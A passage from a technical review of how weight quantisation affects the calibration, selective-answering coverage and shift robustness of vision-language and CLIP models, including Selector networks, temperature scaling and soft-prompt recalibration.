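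According to the 2026 poster, the size of the initial error matters most, and badly calibrated models tend to improve while well-calibrated ones tend to get worse. Well-calibrated models are almost bound to get worse, since an ECE close to zero leaves almost no room for improvement. Badly calibrated models have that room, but they improve only if the change goes in the right direction. Idefics3 with 3-bit MBQ fits the rule, since it started out worse calibrated than Qwen2-VL and improved. The text models of Khan and colleagues do not, because they were badly calibrated from the start and still got much worse at 3 bits.

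Training data seem to influence a model's calibration before quantisation as well as how quantisation changes it. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) traces CLIP's reputation for good calibration mainly to models trained on WIT, and finds that models trained on an 80-million-pair subset of LAION are worse calibrated than ordinary image classifiers. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024) finds that models with similar accuracy differed in calibration when they were trained on different subsets of LAION. A result for CLIP in general can therefore depend on which CLIP models the researchers chose.

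### Unfamiliar classes, blur and misleading backgrounds

The low-pass account's clearest predictions are about unusual images. A model that relies on coarse features should perform better on blurred or noisy images and worse on images where fine detail matters.

The poster reports a test that used real 8-bit arithmetic instead of simulated rounding. A small WIT-trained CLIP model correctly classified 66.3% of the tiny photographs in CIFAR-100 at 8 bits and 64.4% at 16 bits. Under severe blur, accuracy fell to 35.6% at 8 bits and 28.8% at 16 bits, so the 8-bit model's advantage grew from 1.9 to 6.8 percentage points.

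Quantisation-aware training slightly lowered accuracy on natural shifts, which included drawings and other renditions of familiar objects, sketches, and photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong. This drop may be avoidable. *Quantization Meets OOD* (2025) adds a training objective that favours flat solutions, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. At 3 bits, this raised accuracy on PACS, a set of images in several visual styles, by 5.2 points for unfamiliar styles and 2.6 points for familiar ones.

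The results on spurious cues are less encouraging. CounterAnimal contains photographs of animals in their usual surroundings and in unusual ones, such as a polar bear in a jungle. If $A_N$ is the accuracy on the usual photographs and $A_C$ the accuracy on the unusual ones, the relative gap is $(A_N - A_C)/A_N$. The first version of the paper gives both accuracies for a WIT model: 83.1% and 66.4% before quantisation-aware training, and 82.5% and 64.6% after. The relative gap rose from 20.1% to 21.7%. The poster lists the change in this gap, in percentage points, for three kinds of method:

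| Precision | Ordinary post-training | Quantisation-aware training | Rotation with learned step sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| W8A8 | +2.6 | +1.6 | −0.1 |
| W6A8 | +2.8 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| W4A8 | +12.5 | +9.1 | +4.0 |

At 4 bits, every method made the model depend more on the background. At 8 bits, the best method left the gap unchanged, so rounding does not have to increase reliance on spurious cues.

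Bouguerra and colleagues also report that quantised models can be better at flagging unfamiliar inputs. In this task, a model should be more confident about images from the classes on its list than about images from other classes. AUROC here measures how well its scores separate these two groups, not right answers from wrong ones. The first version of the paper lists results for basic post-training rounding of the image encoder, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar one, and the highest class probability as the score:

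| CLIP model | Training data | AUROC at 32 bits | AUROC after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | WIT | 94.8 | 78.2 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION | 92.4 | 91.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | WIT | 90.6 | 63.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION | 90.0 | 66.6 |
| ViT-B/32 | WIT | 90.6 | 89.5 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION | 88.7 | 76.0 |

All six models got worse, three of them by more than 15 points, and curated training data did not consistently prevent the decline. Improvements do occur with other scores and datasets. For example, detection with NegLabel, a score designed for CLIP-type models, improved from 84.4 to 86.1 for the larger LAION model when the unfamiliar images were photographs of places. Quantisation can therefore improve detection, but not reliably when a model is rounded without retraining.

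### What would have to hold for generated answers

If the CLIP results carry over to visual question answering, the effect of quantisation on calibration probably depends most on whether the model was overconfident or underconfident beforehand. Current multimodal models are overconfident, according to Kurz and colleagues, as were the LAION versions of CLIP, whose calibration got worse. For calibration to improve in current models, quantisation would have to reduce confidence more than accuracy, which may have happened to Idefics3 with 3-bit MBQ.

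The gains would also have to hold without retraining, since Kurz and colleagues used only post-training methods, and these usually made calibration worse on CLIP. W8A8 results for an image classifier are weak evidence about 3-bit weights in a language model, where Kurz and colleagues found most of the damage.

The low-pass part of the account is more likely to carry over. In Li and colleagues' 3-bit tests of Qwen2-VL-7B, plain rounding did worse than MBQ mainly at reading text in images, and a low-pass filter would remove detail such as small print. This is a reason to expect more errors on questions about fine detail, but it doesn't imply better calibration. The strong components that survive may also include a question-answering model's tendency to guess from the question's wording.

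One could use a single model to test whether quantisation's effect on calibration depends on whether the model starts out underconfident or overconfident. Two different softmax temperatures would produce one version of each kind without changing the greedy answers, and one could then round the weights of both in exactly the same way. If ECE fell in the underconfident version and rose in the overconfident one, the fall would be due to the starting point and would not show that rounding had made the model better at recognising its own errors.

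## Repairing the confidence of a quantised model

Engineers can correct a quantised model's confidence without undoing the quantisation, for example by replacing MaxProb with a Selector, a small network that predicts whether an answer is right. Kurz and colleagues found that this raised coverage at 1% risk for every version of both their models. The 16-bit models also improved, so only part of the improvement comes from repairing damage caused by quantisation. Simpler corrections such as temperature scaling raise or lower confidence overall but do little to improve how it ranks answers.

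### How the Selector works

Whitehead and colleagues designed the Selector for models that choose an answer from a fixed list. Dancette and colleagues adapted it to OFA, which generates its answer token by token, and Kurz and colleagues follow their version. It takes four inputs:

- the image representation, for which the software compares the features of all image tokens and keeps the largest value of each feature
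- the question representation, computed from the question tokens in the same way
- the embedding behind the first output token, which is the list of features from which the model calculates its scores for the first token of the answer
- the joint probability of the answer's tokens, which is MaxProb itself

The software joins these inputs into one long list, $u = [\max_i v_i,\ \max_j q_j,\ o_1,\ p]$, and passes it through a network with two layers:

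$$g(x) = w_2^{\top}\,\sigma(W_1 u + b_1) + b_2.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, and training sets the values of $W_1$, $b_1$, $w_2$ and $b_2$. The weights of the question-answering model stay fixed, so the Selector affects whether the model gives an answer but not the answer itself.

The embedding used to predict the first output token is probably the most useful input to a Selector, because it can combine information from the image and the question. Qwen2-VL and Idefics3 process their input from left to right, so if the image comes before the question, the features of the image tokens contain no information about the question. Whitehead and colleagues trained Selectors for CLIP-ViL on one kind of input at a time. Coverage at 1% risk was zero with image features alone and 0.02% with question features alone. The scores of the candidate answers gave 5.1%, compared with 3.3%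 for MaxProb. Features that combined the image and the question gave 13.3%, about the same as all the inputs together (12.9%).

The training target is the VQA score $s$ of the model's answer, including partial credit. When training minimises the squared difference between $g(x)$ and $s$, the ideal output is the expected score $E[s \mid u]$, which is calibrated by definition and gives the best ranking that the inputs allow. When Whitehead and colleagues instead trained the network to classify answers as right or wrong, coverage at 1% risk fell from 12.9% to 6.5%. They think this is because a classifier cannot learn to rank a fully correct answer above a partly correct one. The size of the network matters less, with coverage of 10.4% for one layer and 13.3% for a four-layer transformer.

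The Selector should be trained on questions that the question-answering model has not seen in training. The model may get most of its own training questions right, so a Selector trained on those can learn to accept nearly every answer. Dancette and colleagues found that CLIP-ViL covered 15.8% of questions at 1% risk when its Selector was trained on separate questions, but only 6.5% when the model and Selector were trained on the same questions. OFA did not have this problem, perhaps because it fitted its training data less closely. Kurz and colleagues train on a fixed share of the VQAv2 validation set, following Whitehead and colleagues, who used 40% of it, or 86,138 questions.

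### What the Selector recovers

The table gives the coverage at 1% risk that Kurz and colleagues measured on VQAv2, in per cent:

| Version | Idefics3, MaxProb | Idefics3, Selector | Qwen2-VL, MaxProb | Qwen2-VL, Selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 23.6 | 36.3 | 42.6 | 46.4 |
| 8 bits, HQQ | 24.0 | 35.7 | 42.7 | 46.5 |
| 8 bits, MBQ | 23.9 | 36.4 | 42.6 | 45.9 |
| 4 bits, HQQ | 16.3 | 30.3 | 39.5 | 43.7 |
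| 4 bits, MBQ | 18.0 | 32.9 | 41.1 | 45.4 |
| 3 bits, HQQ | 0.1 | 7.0 | 21.2 | 37.1 |
| 3 bits, MBQ | 7.2 | 19.7 | 37.7 | 40.8 |

With a Selector, Idefics3 in 4-bit MBQ covers 32.9% of the questions, well above the 23.6% of the 16-bit model with MaxProb, so the smaller system is the better choice of the two. But the 16-bit model also improves with a Selector, to 36.3%, so quantisation still lowers coverage by 3.4 points, compared with 5.6 points when both versions use MaxProb. Of the 14.9 points that the 4-bit model gains from the Selector, 12.7 match the 16-bit model's gain, and the remaining 2.2 offset part of the loss from quantisation.

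The same calculation for all the 4-bit and 3-bit versions gives the coverage lost to quantisation, in percentage points:

| Version | Loss with MaxProb | Loss with Selector |
|---|---|---|
| Idefics3, 4 bits, HQQ | 7.3 | 6.0 |
| Idefics3, 4 bits, MBQ | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Idefics3, 3 bits, HQQ | 23.5 | 29.3 |
| Idefics3, 3 bits, MBQ | 16.4 | 16.6 |
| Qwen2-VL, 4 bits, HQQ | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2-VL, 4 bits, MBQ | 1.5 | 1.0 |
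| Qwen2-VL, 3 bits, HQQ | 21.4 | 9.3 |
| Qwen2-VL, 3 bits, MBQ | 4.9 | 5.6 |

The Selector helps most clearly in Qwen2-VL with 3-bit HQQ, where it cuts the loss by more than half. That model had kept most of its accuracy but ranked its answers badly. Its internal features must still have contained information about its errors that its token probabilities no longer reflected.

For Idefics3 with 3-bit MBQ, replacing MaxProb with Selectors raises coverage from 7.2% to 19.7%, but the 16-bit model gains just as much, so the loss in percentage points stays the same. The relative loss looks better, with the quantised model keeping 54% of the 16-bit model's coverage with Selectors, compared with 31% with MaxProb. Lower accuracy accounts for about half of the remaining loss. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 71.2%, which lowers the coverage ceiling at 1% risk by 8.2 points, and no Selector can recover correct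 answers that the model no longer gives.

Kurz and colleagues conclude that the Selector restores reliability to about the level of the 16-bit model, except at 3 bits. This holds if the 16-bit model uses MaxProb. If the 16-bit model also uses a Selector, 4-bit Qwen2-VL comes within 1 to 3 points of its 16-bit version, and 4-bit Idefics3 comes within 3 to 6.

Effective reliability leads to a similar conclusion. With a penalty of 100 for a wrong answer, Idefics3 in 4-bit MBQ scores 9.3 with MaxProb and 19.0 with a Selector, and the 16-bit model scores 12.3 and 20.4. The 1.4-point difference between the Selector scores is too small to interpret. The 8-bit versions are almost identical to the 16-bit model but score 21.6 and 22.4, so differences of two points can arise by chance.

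It is less clear why the Selector helps. Kurz and colleagues observe that its output correlates closely with the model's own confidence, and suggest that it stabilises distorted activations rather than learning an independent signal of uncertainty. But the Selector takes the activations as input and cannot change them, and we would expect the correlation anyway because MaxProb is another of its inputs. Training one Selector with only MaxProb as input and another without MaxProb would show where the improvement comes from.

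### Calibration error, and whether each model has its own Selector

The Selector also lowers calibration error in most cases. These are the ECE values in percentage points:

| Version | Idefics3, MaxProb | Idefics3, Selector | Qwen2-VL, MaxProb | Qwen2-VL, Selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 5.1 | 1.4 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 8 bits, HQQ | 5.1 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| 8 bits, MBQ | 5.1 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
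| 4 bits, HQQ | 6.1 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| 4 bits, MBQ | 5.2 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| 3 bits, HQQ | 7.9 | 7.0 | 9.1 | 4.3 |
| 3 bits, MBQ | 3.9 | 1.4 | 4.6 | 1.7 |

The Selector lowers ECE in 13 of the 14 comparisons, although Kurz and colleagues write that it does so consistently. The exception is Qwen2-VL with 8-bit HQQ, where ECE rises from 3.5 to 4.3. This matters little in practice, since coverage at 1% risk still improves from 42.7% to 46.5%.

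The paper does not state whether each quantised version has its own Selector. It refers to "the Selectors", which could mean one for each of the fourteen versions or one for each of the two models. The ECE values suggest one for each version. The three versions of Idefics3 at 16 and 8 bits behave almost identically, with the same accuracy and the same ECE under MaxProb, so a single Selector would receive nearly the same inputs from each and should have nearly the same ECE. The Selector ECEs are instead 1.4, 3.4 and 1.9, a spread that separate training runs could easily produce. The ECE of 7.0 for Idefics3 with 3-bit HQQ fits this explanation less well, because a Selector trained on that model's own answers should at least predict their average score correctly.

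A Selector trained on the 16-bit model might misjudge a quantised version, because rounding changes both the features that the Selector uses and the set of questions that the model gets wrong. Each new version would then need its own Selector, which would make the repair more work. One could test this by applying the 16-bit model's Selector unchanged to each quantised version and comparing it with a Selector trained on that version.

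### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is a much cheaper correction. It divides every logit by the same number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence and one below 1 raises it, without changing which token is most probable. Refitting the logit scale in CLIP is the same operation. To choose $T$, one finds the value that makes the correct answers most probable overall on a set of questions with known answers.

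Suppose a quantised model gives half of its answers with a logit margin of 4 over a single rival and half with a margin of 2. Its confidence is 0.98 in the first half, where 88% of answers are right, and 0.88 in the second, where 73% are right. The ECE is about 0.13. A temperature of $T = 2$ halves the margins to 2 and 1, which lowers the confidences to 0.88 and 0.73 and the ECE to almost zero. Coverage at 1% risk stays at zero, because 12% of answers are wrong even in the more confident half.

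The order of the answers does not change because, with two candidates, confidence depends only on the margin:

$$p_1(T) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m/T}}.$$

For any fixed $T$, a larger margin gives a higher confidence. Whitehead and colleagues left temperature scaling out of their tests for this reason.

Temperature scaling is guaranteed to preserve the confidence ranking only when there are two candidates, or when one rescales the finished confidence and not the logits of the whole vocabulary. For example, at $T = 1$, an answer with a single rival at a logit margin of 2 has a confidence of 0.88, while an answer to another question with ten rivals, each at a margin of 5, has a confidence of 0.94. At $T = 2$ the confidences are 0.73 and 0.55, so the order reverses. Answers of different lengths can also swap ranks under MaxProb. A one-token answer with a probability of 0.80 ranks just below a two-token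 answer with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.90, whose product is 0.81. If each token has one rival, $T = 2$ turns these values into 0.67 and 0.56. Such changes could help or harm the ranking, and the choice of $T$ does not favour the helpful ones.

If rounding multiplies every margin by 0.8, setting $T$ to 0.8 therefore restores the original confidences exactly. But no single temperature can correct for rounding that adds a different random error to each margin. The large losses of coverage at 3 bits, which in Qwen2-VL come with little loss of accuracy, are mostly due to such errors.

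Vector scaling is more flexible because it fits a separate multiplier and offset for each possible answer. It might correct a bias like the small text model's preference for option A after quantisation, by lowering that option's score. Whitehead and colleagues found that vector scaling raised CLIP-ViL's coverage at 1% risk from 6.8% to 12.4%, a smaller gain than the Selector's. But CLIP-ViL has a fixed list of answers. A model that generates text would need a multiplier and an offset for every token in its vocabulary, and most of those tokens would rarely appear in the training questions.

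### Recalibration with a learned prompt

*Quantized Can Still Be Calibrated* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a correction developed specifically for quantised language models. The researchers worked with text only, using Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B in two 4-bit formats, GPTQ and bitsandbytes. The questions came from CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

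They measured confidence in two ways, neither of which is MaxProb. One is to show the model an answer, ask whether it is correct, and compare the probabilities of the two replies:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes}) + p(\text{no})}.$$

The other is to show the model several candidate answers and ask it to state its confidence in one of them.

The repair is a soft prompt, a series of learned vectors that the software places in front of the input. They look like tokens to the model but need not correspond to any words. The procedure is as follows:

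1. The quantised model answers the training questions, and a program marks each answer as right or wrong.
2. The software adds 256 vectors to the input. Their starting values come from a written instruction to read the question carefully and answer accurately.
3. Training adjusts these vectors to make the correct verdict on each answer more probable. The model's own weights stay frozen.

The training set has up to 4,000 examples from each of the two datasets, and training makes 50 passes over it.

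Zhong and colleagues report lower calibration error in 38 of 48 comparisons. Half of these comparisons use their own measure, the upper bound of calibration error (UBCE), which is the average absolute difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). UBCE is a poor measure of calibration because it can improve when a model becomes more overconfident. If a model is right 70% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.7, it is perfectly calibrated, but its UBCE is $0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42$. If it always reports 1.0, its UBCE falls to 0.30.

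The other half use the Brier score, the average squared difference, which does not have this flaw. It gives 0.21 for the calibrated model and 0.30 for the overconfident one. The soft prompt improved the Brier score in 19 of 24 comparisons. Mistral benefited most, and its score fell by 26 to 44%. But quantisation had changed Mistral's Brier score by no more than 3% in either direction, so nearly all of this improvement corrects weaknesses that the 16-bit model already had. As with the Selector, measuring the repair itself would require giving the 16-bit model a trained prompt too, a comparison the paper does not report.

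Zhong and colleagues also compared their method with temperature scaling and with isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from old confidences to new ones. The table shows Brier scores for the quantised Mistral on ARC-Challenge:

| Method | GPTQ, yes-or-no | GPTQ, stated | bitsandbytes, yes-or-no | bitsandbytes, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.249 | 0.251 | 0.249 | 0.251 |
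| Isotonic regression | 0.261 | 0.248 | 0.298 | 0.248 |
| Soft prompt | 0.181 | 0.244 | 0.176 | 0.286 |

The paper states that the soft prompt wins on every metric, but it has the worst score in the last column. The scores for temperature scaling are also suspiciously close to 0.25, the score for a constant confidence of 0.5. The fitted temperature was probably so high that it removed nearly all the differences in confidence between answers. This could happen if the original confidence contained almost no information about which answers were right, and it makes temperature scaling a weak baseline. For the yes-or-no confidence, the soft prompt clearly adds information, since no constant confidence could score as low as 0.18 when about half or two thirds of the answers are right. For the stated confidence, the soft prompt is either barely better than a constant or worse.

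Unlike a Selector, a soft prompt can change the model's answers. The quantised Mistral's accuracy rose by an average of 7 points on the two datasets that supplied the training questions. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the quantised Llama's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 64.9%. A similar prompt could be trained for visual questions, but these results are only indirect evidence that it would work. They also do not include coverage at a given risk.

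### What each repair requires

All these methods need questions with known answers, but they differ in how many questions and how much access to the model they need.

| Repair | Questions with known answers | Access to the model | Computation | Can improve ranking | Can change answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | relatively few, to fit one number | logits | very little | not reliably | no |
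| Vector scaling | enough to cover every common answer | logits | little | yes | yes |
| Selector | tens of thousands in published tests | internal features and token probabilities | one run over the training questions, then a small network | yes | no |
| Soft prompt | up to 8,000 in the published test | input embeddings and gradients | many training passes through the full model | yes | yes |

A Selector can work with fewer training questions than the published tests use. Dancette and colleagues trained one for OFA-Base on about 530,000 questions and reached 27.7% coverage at 1% risk. With 5% of that data, about 26,500 questions, it still reached 22.6%, compared with 14.9% for MaxProb. But collecting tens of thousands of human answers for a new use is expensive, and a company that can reach a model only through an online service usually cannot obtain its internal features.

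The main drawback of a soft prompt is the computation it requires. On an A100 graphics processor, Zhong and colleagues processed six training examples a second with bitsandbytes and four with GPTQ. At those rates, fifty passes over 8,000 examples would take about 19 hours with bitsandbytes and 28 with GPTQ. The yes-or-no confidence also requires asking the model a second question for every answer, whereas the Selector reuses features the model has already computed.

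One could instead use the labelled questions to train the question-answering model further. Whitehead and colleagues compared the two uses with CLIP-ViL at 16 bits or more. Adding the 86,000 questions to the model's training data raised coverage at 1% risk from 3.3% to 6.6%, and training a Selector on them raised it to 12.9%. Under strict error limits, knowing which answers to withhold helped more than a small gain in accuracy. At 20% risk, the extra training gave slightly higher coverage than the Selector, 83.3% against 82.3%.

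The variational training of Wieczorek and colleagues also improves calibration and abstention, mainly at error limits of 1% or less. But it is applied while the model learns the task, so it is not a way to repair a model that is already quantised. Whether its benefits would remain after quantisation is an open question.

### Fitting the threshold again

A confidence threshold chosen for the 16-bit model may be wrong for the quantised one. Suppose a system accepts the original model's answers when their confidence is at least 0.95, which corresponds to a margin of 2.94 over a single rival. If rounding multiplies every margin by 0.8, only answers with an original margin of at least 3.68, or an original confidence of 0.975, will pass. The system would reject many good answers it previously accepted. If rounding instead produces confident errors, more wrong answers will pass and the risk will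 exceed the limit. Because rounding can have both effects, we cannot tell in advance whether to raise or lower the threshold.

Kurz and colleagues do not report how a threshold fitted on the 16-bit model performs on a quantised one. Their coverage figures use the best threshold for each version, so they show the coverage possible after refitting. Adding a Selector or changing the temperature also changes the confidence scale, so the threshold has to be fitted after these steps.

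Refitting works well when the new questions resemble those used for the fit. Dancette and colleagues fitted thresholds for 1% risk on 21,878 validation questions, for 15 combinations of unquantised model and confidence score. On the VQAv2 test questions, the actual risk ranged from 0.72% to 1.18%.

With fewer questions the result is less dependable. If $n$ questions have known answers and the model answers a share $C$ of them, the standard error of the measured risk $r$ is roughly

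$$\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{nC}}.$$

Idefics3, quantised to 4 bits with MBQ and paired with a Selector, has a coverage $C$ of about 0.33 at 1% risk. The standard error of the measured risk is 0.12 percentage points with 21,878 questions but 0.55 with 1,000, so a threshold that appears to keep the risk at 1% on the smaller set could easily allow 1.5% or 2%. An engineer with so few questions should aim for a lower risk than the actual limit, although this reduces coverage somewhat.

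## Unfamiliar questions and degraded images

Quantised models remain less accurate and less reliable than their 16-bit originals on less familiar questions and images, but it is unproven whether their accuracy and reliability also drop more than the originals' do. Kurz and colleagues moved their models from VQAv2 to two harder datasets, and Ferdous degraded the same photographs in 18 ways. At any precision, a confidence threshold fitted on familiar inputs can let many more errors through on unfamiliar ones.

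### AdVQA: questions that fooled a model

AdVQA changes the questions but keeps the kind of image. Its pictures come from COCO, as VQAv2's do. Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, asked crowd workers to find questions that MoViE+MCAN, the winner of the 2020 VQA challenge, got wrong. They collected the data in three stages:

1. A worker looked at an image and put questions to the model until it gave a wrong answer. A successful question took about five tries and four minutes.
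2. Two other workers checked that the answer was wrong and that the image was both necessary and sufficient to answer the question. A third worker settled disagreements.
3. Ten people answered each of the 28,522 remaining questions.

For a photograph of a cat wearing a tie, the question in VQAv2 is whether the cat looks happy, while the one in AdVQA is how many cartoon drawings are on the tie. Human answers scored 80.8% on VQAv2 and 91.2% on AdVQA, but VisualBERT's score fell from 70.4% to 28.7%. Giving the most common answer to each type of question, without looking at the image, scored 27.4% on AdVQA.

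Some of the difficulty of AdVQA is specific to one trained copy of MoViE+MCAN. That copy scored 10.3% on the dataset, while another trained from a different random seed scored 26.6%. Even the best model, which could read text in images, scored only 33.5%.

### VizWiz: photographs by blind people

VizWiz changes both the images and the questions. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) presents a dataset built from about 31,000 requests that blind people made through a phone app. Each user took a photograph and recorded a spoken question about it. Many of the photographs are blurred, dark or badly framed because the photographers could not check them. The questions are more conversational than typed ones, and some recordings miss the beginning or end of the question.

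Ten crowd workers answered each question. They could reply "unanswerable", or "unsuitable image" if the photograph was too poor. They judged that about 28% of the questions could not be answered, including one about an expiry date and one about who a letter was for.

These questions complicate the scoring because the software treats the reply "unanswerable" as an answer, not an abstention, so a model that generates it can earn full marks. A model that always names an object instead can score little more than 72%, which limits its coverage at 1% risk to about 73%. Instructions in the prompt could therefore change the results considerably. Kurz and colleagues do not state whether they told their models that "unanswerable" was an acceptable reply.

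### Mixing unfamiliar questions into the test

In real use, familiar and unfamiliar questions arrive together. Dancette and colleagues imitated this with unquantised models by replacing part of the VQAv2 test set with AdVQA questions. They trained the models and Selectors on VQAv2 alone. The table shows what happened to OFA-Large when one question in ten came from AdVQA:

| | VQAv2 only | 10% AdVQA |
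|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77.5% | 74.6% |
| Coverage at 1% risk, MaxProb | 20.6% | 4.8% |
| Coverage at 1% risk, Selector | 30.9% | 23.5% |
| Effective reliability at a penalty of 100, MaxProb | 8.2 | 0.2 |
| Effective reliability at a penalty of 100, Selector | 17.6 | 9.9 |

Accuracy fell by three points, but MaxProb's coverage fell by more than three quarters. The two accuracy figures imply that the model answered about 48% of the AdVQA questions correctly. In a test of 1,000 questions, 100 would come from AdVQA, and the model would get about 52 of them wrong. Just three of those wrong answers among the 206 most confident would be enough to push the error rate in that group above 1%. Rounding Qwen2-VL to 3 bits with HQQ had a similar effect on VQAv2, where accuracy fell by 2.9 points and coverage halved.

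The Selector lost only about a quarter of its coverage, so it helps more on mixed questions than on familiar ones. But when two thirds of the questions came from AdVQA, even the best Selectors covered only about 10% of them at 5% risk, and MaxProb covered less than 2%.

Training a Selector on some unfamiliar questions does not necessarily improve its performance on others. Dancette and colleagues added questions from VizWiz and from OK-VQA, a dataset that requires outside knowledge, to the Selector's training data. With 10% AdVQA in the test, coverage at 1% risk fell slightly, from 19.0% to 18.5%. Giving the Selector extra scores designed to detect unusual inputs raised coverage by less than one point.

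Kurz and colleagues extended this kind of test to quantised models. They plotted accuracy and coverage for each version of Qwen2-VL and Idefics3 as the test set changed from VQAv2 to AdVQA and then to VizWiz. They labelled each mixture with its percentages of AdVQA and VizWiz.

The paper reports that accuracy and reliability fall on the unfamiliar data roughly in proportion to what each version had lost on VQAv2. The 3-bit versions, which had lost the most, therefore remain the weakest. Versions quantised with MBQ decline more smoothly than those quantised with HQQ, especially under moderate shifts. The Selector raises coverage in all cases, but coverage still collapses under severe shifts.

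Coverage at risk is optimistic here because it is calculated with the best threshold for each mixture. Effective reliability uses a threshold chosen on VQAv2, which is closer to real use. For a version of OFA-Large that Dancette and colleagues trained on more data, effective reliability with MaxProb was −2.5 when 10% of the questions came from AdVQA, which is worse than never answering.

### Worse everywhere, or more sensitive to change?

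A quantised model can be worse than the original on every dataset without being more sensitive to unfamiliar inputs. To measure sensitivity, one has to check whether the gap between the two models widens:

$$D = \bigl(a_{16}^{\text{new}} - a_{q}^{\text{new}}\bigr) - \bigl(a_{16}^{\text{old}} - a_{q}^{\text{old}}\bigr).$$

$a_{16}$ is the accuracy of the 16-bit model, $a_q$ is the accuracy of the quantised model, and "old" and "new" stand for familiar and unfamiliar questions. If $D$ is positive, the quantised model loses more accuracy than the 16-bit model when the questions are unfamiliar.

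On VQAv2, Idefics3 scored 79.3% at 16 bits and 64.0% at 3 bits with HQQ, a gap of 15.3 points. Suppose that the 16-bit model scores 50% on an unfamiliar dataset. The 3-bit model could then follow any of these patterns:

| Pattern | 3-bit accuracy on the unfamiliar data | Gap to 16 bits | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| It keeps the same share of the original's accuracy | 40.4% | 9.6 | −5.7 |
| It stays the same number of points behind | 34.7% | 15.3 | 0 |
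| It loses more from the change | below 34.7% | above 15.3 | positive |

Kurz and colleagues describe the losses as roughly proportional, which best fits the first row, but they also write that quantisation "amplifies" the models' robustness trends, which seems closer to the last row. Their graph supports the claim that quantised models are worse throughout, but does not establish that they lose more under shift. The paper lists no values for AdVQA or VizWiz, so readers can only estimate $D$ by eye.

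Coverage is even harder to compare this way, because it cannot fall below zero. With MaxProb, the 3-bit HQQ version of Idefics3 had 0.1% coverage at 1% risk on VQAv2, so it could lose at most 0.1 points on harder questions, while the 16-bit version could lose 23.6 points. If the two curves meet near zero, neither model is usable, and the 3-bit model's smaller drop is not evidence that it is robust.

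$D$ may be positive in some cases, partly because difficult questions probably leave more answers nearly tied, and rounding changes those most easily. This need not lower accuracy much, since switching between two equally likely answers makes no difference on average. A stronger reason is that many AdVQA questions require reading text in the image. In the 3-bit tests by Li and colleagues, plain rounding harmed Qwen2-VL-7B most on benchmarks of that skill.

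The most direct test of whether quantisation adds failures when inputs shift uses robot-control models, which take camera images and an instruction and output movements. *LoopQ* (2026) ran quantised versions on a fixed set of tasks altered by changes such as a new camera angle, different lighting or a reworded instruction. For two of the models, general-purpose 4-bit methods made a significant difference in only 3 of 56 comparisons, about as many as chance would produce. A third model, UniVLA, had more widespread losses, including 8.6 points with AWQ under changed lighting. QuantVLA, a quantisation method designed for robot control, lost 10.8 points when the camera moved.

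*LoopQ* concludes that quantisation error and shift seem to compound, but its results vary so much that the effect seems to depend on the model and method. It also finds that neither AWQ nor GPTQ is significantly more robust than round-to-nearest on any of the four models it tests. The advantage that Kurz and colleagues report for MBQ may therefore not extend to data-aware methods in general.

Other image tests are inconclusive. Erol's blur test used only 100 images, and the way they were chosen favoured the NF4 model. In *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, the quantised CLIP-type models did better on blurred images but worse on natural changes such as drawings.

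### Poor photographs at 16 and 4 bits

Ferdous made the 18 degraded versions of each food photograph by applying six defects at three severities:

- JPEG compression, with the quality setting reduced to 30, 15 and 7
- horizontal motion blur of increasing width
- low light, with brightness cut to 50%, 30% and 15% and noise added
- glare, with brightness multiplied by 1.6, 2.2 and 3
- rotation by 5, 12 and 20 degrees
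- shrinking the image to 50%, 30% and 15% of its size and enlarging it again

Three versions of Qwen2-VL answered the same questions in these 18 conditions and on the clean originals, giving 5,700 answers in total. All figures in the table except those in the last row are averages over the 19 conditions.

| | 2B, 16 bits | 2B, NF4 | 7B, NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.4% | 88.8% | 93.5% |
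| AUROC of token probability | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Replies with a readable stated confidence | 99% | 64% | 100% |
| Accuracy in the most severe low light | 60% | 59% | 80% |

As explained earlier, quantisation reduced the 2B model's accuracy only slightly, but its confidence scores became much worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. Part of that drop in AUROC may come from the format of the replies.

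In the most severe low light, quantisation lowered the 2B model's accuracy by one point, or one photograph. This is no more than the average drop, so darkness did not make quantisation more harmful to accuracy. For the ranking of answers, Ferdous compares the two precisions only through averages, which cannot show whether the gap between 0.95 and 0.80 grows as the images get worse.

Stated confidence was a poor guide to whether an answer was correct in all three versions. Even for the 7B model, it was at or near chance in 8 of the 19 conditions, including all three levels of low light. The apparent improvement from 0.56 to 0.61 when the 2B model was quantised means little, because the 0.61 covers only the replies that contained a number.

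### A threshold set on clean photographs

A deployed system usually applies one confidence threshold to all photographs. Ferdous therefore set a threshold on the mean token probability at which each NF4 model answered 90% of the clean photographs, and used the same threshold for the degraded ones.

| Model | Condition | Answered | Right among those answered | Wrong answers given, as a share of all photographs |
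|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, NF4 | clean | 90% | 98% | 2% |
| | severe low light | 48% | 88% | 6% |
| | severe glare | 65% | 82% | 12% |
| 7B, NF4 | clean | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| | severe low light | 39% | 100% | 0% |
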